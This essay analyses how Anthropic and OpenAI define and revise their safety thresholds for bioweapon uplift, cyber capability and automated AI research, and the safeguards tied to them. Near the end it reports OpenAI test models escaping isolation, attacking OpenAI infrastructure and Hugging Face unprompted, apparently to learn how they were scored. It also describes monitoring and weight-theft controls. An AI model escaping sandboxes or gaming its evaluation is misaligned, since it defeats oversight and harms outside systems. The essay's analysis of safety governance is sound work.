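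Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task unaided, about 28% could do it with a language model, but the figure could be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

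#### Why the trial settles neither side

People who think the danger is exaggerated can cite the main result, that eight weeks of access to several of the world's best models, with no classifiers restricting them, did not visibly increase the number of people who finished. The interval also makes a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase per task, unlikely for similar people using similar models.

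The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, about 20 times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase from a 6.6% success rate.

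The trial also differed from the threat in ways that could make the models look weaker than they are. The sessions totalled 156 hours, less than a tenth of a working year, while the 2024 threshold allowed an attacker up to a year. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for advice. A determined attacker might do better. But the organisers also supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which spared participants some of the hardest parts. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

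Researchers disagree about how much a lack of practical skill holds attackers back. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. He had no language model, so his case suggests that the barrier may be low but doesn't show how much a model would lower it. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half the people without a language model managed to grow cells, which was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But far fewer novices than expected completed DNA assembly and virus production.

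Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether an increase of 1.4 times counts as significant help, so even a perfectly precise result wouldn't have shown whether the models had crossed the threshold. Hong and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on what counts as meaningful help to novices.

OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the trial ended, and participants got access to both partway through. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic cites this delay as one reason such studies leave the question open. A reassuring result about last year's models is weak evidence about this year's, and an alarming result would arrive after people had been using the tested models for months.

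### Why the cyber threshold was easier to call

OpenAI resolved a similar uncertainty in less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and kept testing. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

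A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in either of two ways:

- Working without human help, it can find zero-day flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them, in many critical systems that are hardened and in real use.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the makers don't yet know about. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one its makers have specially protected against attack.

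OpenAI began with a public benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. Astra scored 100%. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this second set, Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

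Experts then had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These results are much easier to interpret than a virology score. An exploit either gives the attacker control of the machine or fails, and a tester can find out within minutes by running it on one of the laboratory's own computers. The test also closely resembles the real threat, because an attacker would run the same code against the same kind of browser, and no step depends on a novice's manual skill. In biology, a tester stops well short of making a weapon and has to estimate how the remaining steps would go.

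A flaw that nobody has reported can't have been in the training data, and a model is very unlikely to produce a working attack on a hardened browser by luck, so such a test gives very few false alarms. If the test in the earlier example flagged 90% of dangerous models but only 1% of safe ones, 90 of the 99 flagged models, or 91%, would be dangerous. A success can therefore establish that a model is dangerous. A failure would have been less informative, because another week of attempts might have succeeded.

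OpenAI's wording was still partly vague. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the company described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. A strict reader could ask for more systems, or for proof that the experts had not helped during the tests. OpenAI also judged its own model on evidence that outsiders could not fully reproduce. But the attacks were strong enough that the designation seems reasonable. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate, because the announcement obliged it to do more work before release.

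### New wording for novel weapons

Anthropic's second biological and chemical threshold covers weapons more dangerous than those already known. Anthropic rewrote it on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy. The system card for Opus 4.8 prints the old and new versions of the threshold side by side.

| | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |
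| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What they achieve | They make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | They complete the whole process, from design to deployment, which would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists |
| Possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

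Footnotes to the new version add that "a few" means something like hundreds of specialists and that "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic says in its changelog that it changed the threshold to more closely match the threat it was concerned about. In the system card, it calls the new text a clarification of what it had always intended. It believes its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold also apply to the new one.

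That may be true of every earlier model, but it doesn't show that the two thresholds are equally strict. A future model that gave skilled teams a great deal of help but couldn't replace a world-leading specialist would cross the old threshold but not the new one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes roughly this situation, in which the company's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the reworded threshold. No one can settle whether they would have met the old one, because Anthropic never defined "significantly".

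Anthropic's new version requires a larger contribution from the model, but it also covers smaller catastrophes. The old version applied only to harm far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one includes harm on the same scale.

The new version is more specific about who the attackers are and which obstacle the model removes. This gives testers a clearer question but leaves out other ways a model could add to the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers the loss of the expertise barrier a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will look at nothing else. For instance, a model might let a team that already has a specialist work much faster. Anthropic says in the system card that it is uncertain how much Opus 4.8 could speed up such a team.

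Testing for "functional substitution" is also hard. Anthropic ran two automated tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. One was the RNA exercise, which Dyno had previously given to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology. Opus 4.8 beat at least 90% of them at predicting how sequences would behave, but did not reach the top quarter at designing new ones. Anthropic calls success at such tasks necessary but insufficient for designing novel biological sequences, and design is only one part of the process the threshold describes.

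For its most capable models, Anthropic therefore relies heavily on experts who work with the model and judge its scientific reasoning. It placed Mythos Preview below the novel-weapons threshold because the model was weak at open-ended reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses were worth pursuing. The LessWrong review of Mythos 5.1, a later model, agreed with Anthropic from the public evidence that this model was probably below the threshold too. It also found that Anthropic's judgement may have rested on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers, but disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical ones.

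## One threshold rewritten several times: AI that automates AI research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research five times since 2023. The company singles out this ability because a model that greatly speeds up AI research could bring on every other danger faster than people can prepare for it.

| Version | Key words | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "Tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" | Starting point, for autonomy in general |
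| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating entry-level research, or dramatically speeding up progress | Harder to reach |
| 2.1, March 2025 | "Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher"; separately, "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Same abilities, now two thresholds |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "Compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Much harder than the entry-level line |
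| 3.1, April 2026 | "Double the rate of progress", or replace the whole research staff | Harder, if a reader had taken 3.0 to mean productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Also double "the fastest rate of extended progress" seen without much AI help | Harder again |

### From software tasks to an entry-level researcher

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomy but none specifically for AI research. The benchmark was whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the policy named some placeholder tasks for testing this. By 2024 Anthropic thought other tasks tested it better, so it used those instead. On a strict reading, it should have amended the policy first. In October 2024 Anthropic listed this among the few instances where it had fallen short of the letter of its policy.

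In the same month, Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research itself, which it split in two the following March. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) called the lower one AI R&D-4. A model reached it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic then needed ASL-3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing goals its developers never intended. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute, and it required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop states from stealing the model's weights.

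When Anthropic changed the threshold, no model had yet needed ASL-3 safeguards, so its models had not already crossed the old one. The new threshold was higher, because a junior researcher's job includes much more than tasks that take a few hours.

Anthropic kept the old benchmark as a checkpoint. If a model couldn't do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks by itself, the company would treat both research thresholds as ruled out. This was a sensible proxy, since a model that fails at such tasks won't replace a researcher. But the checkpoint could rule out the thresholds only while models failed it. Once models passed it, Anthropic had to assess directly whether a model could do a researcher's whole job.

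That question is much harder to answer. A junior researcher writes code and runs experiments, but also notices odd results and decides when to abandon an idea. A model could program far faster than any person but be unreliable at the rest. Because the threshold required the model to automate the work "fully", one weak area was enough to keep it from qualifying, even if it did most of the work.

Anthropic (2025) determined that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, in a pilot report written as practice for the case it expected to need for later models. By 10 February 2026, it had judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold either, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for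 every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This was a good way to handle the doubt, because the company did much of the work the threshold required without having to settle whether a model had reached it.

### From a researcher to a rate of progress

Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold and set a new one at a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This is close to the old AI R&D-5 but more exact, because it replaces "dramatic" with a ratio and a fixed period. It is also a much higher bar than AI R&D-4, because a company could automate every junior research job it had and still fall well short of doubling the pace of AI progress.

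Anthropic had therefore removed a threshold that its models were approaching. The difficulty it gave as a reason was real, and it kept part of the old requirement under a separate threshold for models with the opportunity to carry out serious sabotage. For those models, the company promised to publish details of their capabilities and behaviour and of its own monitoring practices. But the change left no threshold between ordinary research assistance and a doubling of progress. Anthropic noted in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

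The company's first Risk Report, also from February, argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR assessed this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, then revised the review to allow for changes that Anthropic was expected to make. Even after the revision, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR was criticizing the evidence, and the risk could still be low.

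Readers soon found an ambiguity in the new threshold. Fitting two years of progress into one could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic meant the former. In April, version 3.1 made this explicit and gave two ways to meet the threshold:

- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
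- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

According to a footnote, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would then grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

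Anthropic said that the April update didn't significantly change the substance. That fairly describes what the company had meant, but anyone who had read the February wording as being about productivity now faced a higher threshold. Two other changes matter more to outsiders. The baseline changed from a historical period, which anyone can study, to an estimate of what would have happened without AI. The test also changed from what one model could do to the pace of progress, including progress that Anthropic only expects.

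### The July 2026 wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added another comparison. Progress must also be twice as fast as in the fastest period of at least three model generations that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions. If a capability index rose by an average of 15 points a year before AI contributed significantly, but by 18 a year during the fastest such period, the April wording would require 30 points a year and the July wording 36. A rise of 32 points would therefore meet only the April requirement.

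Since July, the company has also required that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The April wording required only that it "could lead to" this.

Both edits make the threshold harder to reach. The new comparison has a reasonable technical justification, because progress is uneven and a run of good models might look like a doubling when compared with a slow average. But Anthropic's models were probably not far from the threshold when it made the change. In its August 2026 Risk Report, according to Webull, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. It had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in the models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company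 saw signs of acceleration in automated research and had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one.

Mowshowitz notes in his commentary on that report that Anthropic had replaced simpler definitions of its thresholds with more detailed ones. The added detail narrows what the words can mean, but the threshold still isn't concrete, because two outsiders with the same data could disagree about whether progress had doubled.

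### Why a doubling is hard to check

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress without AI, because its researchers use AI all the time. Any figure is an estimate, and it depends heavily on the method used.

If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 24, progress has sped up 1.6-fold. But if five of the 24 points come from extra computing power, only 19 remain, and the speed-up is 1.27-fold (19/15). One could also argue that the company would have bought the extra computers anyway, so progress without AI would now be 20 points a year, and AI has sped it up 1.2-fold (24/20).

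The figure of 15 is also open to dispute. Without AI, progress might have slowed to 12 points a year as researchers used up the easier ideas, in which case the same 24 points is exactly a doubling. Or a larger staff might have raised it to 18, which would make the speed-up 1.33-fold.

Measuring a rate takes several models, so a company that waits for clear proof of a doubling will get it months after the doubling began. According to UA.News, Anthropic admitted in a share-sale filing that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away and might not in future. The words "or expect" in the threshold let Anthropic act sooner, but the decision then depends on a forecast, which is even harder for an outsider to check.

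METR made the most serious attempt to measure the acceleration, spending 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and publishing its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

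This is good evidence from outside the company that something large has changed. But it doesn't establish whether Anthropic has reached a doubling, because the interval extends well below and well above two. If AI accounts for between half and all of the acceleration, it contributed a speed-up of 1.45 to 1.9 times. METR also compared the past year with the years before it, when AI may already have been helping a little, so the true baseline could be lower.

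Asking the researchers doesn't help much. Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Even if they were right, progress wouldn't be 12 times as fast. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, five of work by the researcher and five of waiting for the computers. If AI does the researcher's part 12 times as fast, the experiment still takes about 5.4 days, a speed-up of 1.85. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, so waiting may not be the main explanation, and the staff may have overestimated their productivity gain.

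### A quarter of the research, but no doubling

Two findings that Anthropic published in September 2026 seem to conflict. The company reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But it also reported, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

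Both can be true, because the index measures who leads the work and the threshold measures how fast AI improves. As a rough illustration, suppose all the research tasks take equally long and must be done one after another. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest went at the old speed, the research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead and can run many experiments at once. It could be smaller if Claude leads mostly minor tasks.

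The index has a weakness too, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People also supervised the tasks that Claude led. Still, an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is a useful warning, and it came while the result of the doubling test was still negative. An index like this would suit the sort of earlier, more easily measured threshold that Anthropic suggested in February but did not write.

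### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, called High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This threshold is closer to the entry-level one that Anthropic abandoned than to anything in Anthropic's current policy.

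The higher threshold, Critical, describes fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider it reached if an AI agent outperformed human research scientists. It would also consider it reached if a leap between model generations, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, took a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and this pace lasted for several months.

OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. At the 1.9-fold rate METR estimated, a developer would be close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. But OpenAI's baseline is a specific past year, so nobody has to imagine progress without AI. People could still argue about what counts as a generation. OpenAI also describes the speed-up as a lagging indicator, meaning it would confirm the change only after it had begun.

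### November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. In the next amendment, on 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), rather than on what it had seen from current models.

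A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the direction of the company's research. They are compatible only because of the April rewrite, since the February wording would have required Anthropic to find a model that could double the pace.

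The Financial Times reported on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The newspaper appears to have been referring to the determination in the prospectus, which had been public for eight days, rather than a new discovery.

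Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- test its own safeguards until its staff find jailbreaks better than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme;
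- report on all of this publicly, with at least one external reviewer.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. It had already launched the security projects by April. None of these goals requires it to stop training or releasing models. The 2025 policy was stricter here because it would have required at least ASL-4 security for a model that caused a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level of protection for the whole industry but doesn't promise to provide it alone.

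*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short text signed by at least 80 researchers, executives and academics, came out in response on the same day as the Financial Times report. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

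The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, issued its own release, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster.

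Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while privately telling investors that it was their "competitive advantage". Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Anthropic's IPO filing gives the charge some support. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next.

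The statement doesn't mention the threshold, though, and the determination is poor evidence that Anthropic was evading its rules. The company relied on a forecast to declare the threshold crossed, before it had identified a model that crossed it. It may have had another reason to be cautious, since a company selling shares can be sued over risks it failed to disclose.

Anthropic has since gone beyond what the threshold required. It postponed training its next flagship model from November to January 2027 to improve protection against theft and control of the model's behaviour, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if the safeguards weren't ready. The company is also trying out a rule that bars it from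 using a new frontier model for research into more powerful ones for the first 14 days after training. Safety research is exempt, so someone will have to decide which projects qualify, but an auditor with access to the company's logs could at least check the dates.

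## Why the required safeguards are hard to fix in advance

The second half of an if-then commitment is a promise about safeguards, which a developer usually makes before the model exists. The developer doesn't yet know which measures will stop an attacker, what they will cost, or whether it will need them during training, during testing or only at release.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's first policy gave detailed safeguards only up to ASL-3. The company expected any description of the higher levels to go out of date, so it planned to define those levels one at a time. It promised to write its ASL-4 evaluations, the tests that would show when ASL-3 safeguards were no longer enough, before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

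Critics noticed in 2023 that Anthropic could keep this promise by publishing a blog post. The company had set no minimum for what the definition must contain, so a few lines about powerful models and better information security would have been enough. A defender of the policy agreed that the ASL-4 part was an IOU, and predicted that people would argue about the definition's quality once Anthropic published it.

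Anthropic restructured the policy before that could happen. In October 2024, version 2.0 ended the practice of naming tests in advance, and with it the need for a promise to define the ASL-4 tests. The following March, version 2.1 described two abilities that would call for more than ASL-3: helping a state's weapons programme and dramatically accelerating AI research. Anthropic could therefore compare Claude Opus 4 with these descriptions when it activated ASL-3 that May. It announced that the model did not need ASL-4, although it still hadn't listed the measures that made up ASL-4.

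Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on Anthropic's version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity, he recalls that people generally took ASL-4 and ASL-5 to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps also resisting jailbreaks by those attackers.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the list. For the higher levels of ability, it now recommends that every developer make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is low. Karnofsky thinks a list of measures makes sense only when people have a good idea of what belongs on it. He thinks this is at least moderately true of ASL-3, whose protections already exist, and much less true of higher levels. If a government asked him today for a law that would keep the risk low, he would suggest something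 like the American system for approving drugs, in which the developer chooses its methods and has to make the case that they work.

Anthropic had already loosened the ASL-3 requirements in the same way. Version 2.0 replaced several specific measures in the 2023 text with a description of what the safeguards had to achieve and a non-binding account of how the company planned to achieve it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* at first objected that the new security standard failed the "LeCun test", which asks whether a policy would still work at a company run by someone who, like the AI researcher Yann LeCun, doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. It later withdrew part of the objection because nobody knew which measures would deserve priority, so a binding list would have wasted effort.

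That seems right, but the same author says that a company that promises an outcome needs a strong outside auditor to check whether it has achieved it. Under version 2.0, the decision rested largely with Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

### Stopping a determined state

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights grades security by the attackers it can withstand. A developer at Security Level 1 can stop an amateur, while one at Security Level 5 (SL5) can stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. Such a state can save zero-day flaws for the attack, tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre, and bribe or threaten employees.

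In a passage Karnofsky quotes, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and said a developer would probably need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. A private company can't run counter-intelligence against a foreign service, and it buys its chips and much of its software from others. The surest way to protect the weights is to keep them on an isolated network that very few people can enter, but researchers at a frontier developer run experiments on the weights all day. Karnofsky thinks such measures are, for now, incompatible with developing AI quickly.

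Anthropic described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by states, but an outsider reading its policy couldn't tell which of two RAND levels it had promised. SL4 protects against the ordinary operations of leading states, and SL5 protects against their highest-priority operations. SL4 is very hard to achieve, and SL5, according to RAND, was out of reach.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

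Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, writes in a comment on Karnofsky's essay that he repeatedly told Anthropic employees the ASL-4 security standard was unachievable, and that they dismissed the objection. Karnofsky says he also thought it unachievable if powerful AI came very soon. He supported the requirement anyway because he wanted developers to agree that such security was desirable and start working towards it, and he assumed they would "figure something out" if time ran short. So ignorance of the future explains only part of the trouble with ASL-4. At least one of the people who wrote the standard doubted it could be met in time, and he had not expected people to treat it as a firm promise.

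### Which insiders ASL-3 had to stop

ASL-3 was the level Anthropic understood best, but its staff still disagreed about what it required. The 2023 version of the RSP required security that would make theft by criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely, and theft by states expensive. Anthropic also said it would publish a fuller list of measures once RAND's report came out. RAND published the report in May 2024, but *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that Anthropic had still not published the list by October.

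Employees were the difficult case because some need access to the weights to do their jobs. Version 2.0 required controls against most insider risk but excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. It apparently still covered an equally skilled engineer who stole the weights for money or out of conviction.

Karnofsky says some people at Anthropic believed the company was aiming to stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard did not cover these employees at all.

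Anthropic put much of its effort into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These work because the weights are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief with a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy them in under half an hour. If the controls hold outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes about 23 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice. The controls protect much less against an employee who can change the limit.

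On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic settled the question by choosing the reading that was easier to meet. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. The category covered people who had, or could request, regular access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic presented this as a minor change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, accused the company of quietly lowering the requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor, since outsiders didn't know how many employees could get such access or which systems counted.

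Greenblatt's complaint about the timing is hard to answer. A company can correct an unrealistic standard a year early without raising much suspicion, but Anthropic changed its standard just before it was due to apply. The substance of the change is easier to defend if Karnofsky is right that the stricter reading could not be met. But Karnofsky also thinks Anthropic probably met the easier reading even without its bandwidth controls. If so, the final standard required little that the company wasn't already doing, and most of the pressure to improve had come from the ambiguity.

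He is also unsure whether Anthropic chose the right target, because the focus on protecting weights may have drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. A precise list of weight-protection measures, written in 2023, would have made such a mistake harder to correct.

### Safeguards at the wrong stage

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models attacked real systems before they were released, while the company was still testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.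 Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

All this happened before any public release, the point at which OpenAI's rules became most demanding. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set these requirements for models with dangerous cyber abilities:

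| Stage | Model at the High threshold | Model at the Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Security controls at the High standard | Stop further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Large-scale internal use | Also, safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend | Not specified |
| External release | Also, safeguards against misuse by customers | Not specified |

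The table required safeguards against a High model acting on its own only once OpenAI began using the model internally at large scale. A capability test is not a release and doesn't clearly count as large-scale internal use, so it may not have triggered those safeguards, although the High security controls did apply.

The framework's testing method added to the danger. To get a model's best performance, OpenAI had its testers use a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons and give it the best available tools. A model may therefore be least restrained during testing, when the developer knows the least about it.

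OpenAI had foreseen the general problem. In the entry on High cyber ability, it warned that a model able to get past sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off environment) or monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. But it expected this threat to matter later in a model's life.

OpenAI made the same misjudgement about monitoring. It already monitored its internal coding agents and its main runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. It considered those the riskiest uses and did not monitor every test. The models that attacked Hugging Face were not monitored because the company had underestimated what they could do, according to Jakub Pachocki's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

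#### The price of monitoring

A month later, OpenAI described its new system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

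The company now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

Nobody could have budgeted for this when OpenAI last revised the framework in April 2025, because the system didn't exist and its cost depends on how many tests and training runs need it. A developer that had promised to monitor "all high-risk activity" would also have had to decide what counted as high-risk, and OpenAI's choice turned out to be wrong.

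The delays also cost money. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

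#### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It said the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing with the models' abilities. It wanted a framework that covered training as well as deployment and took more account of the environments in which models operate. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. In its own post, the company named the attack and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that had made the work more urgent.

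No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and mentioned that a framework was in preparation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out protections for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. These measures fill much of the gap in the 2025 table, but OpenAI has described them in posts and hasn't added them to the document outsiders would use to hold it to its commitments.

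In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. The company had also left the Critical safeguards blank and promised to halt development until it had specified them. This was sensible when nobody could yet describe the safeguards, because it made their absence a reason to stop. It still left OpenAI to write the missing standard and judge whether it had met it. Some Astra training continued in August under the stricter controls, and the company released the model within four weeks of its first warning.

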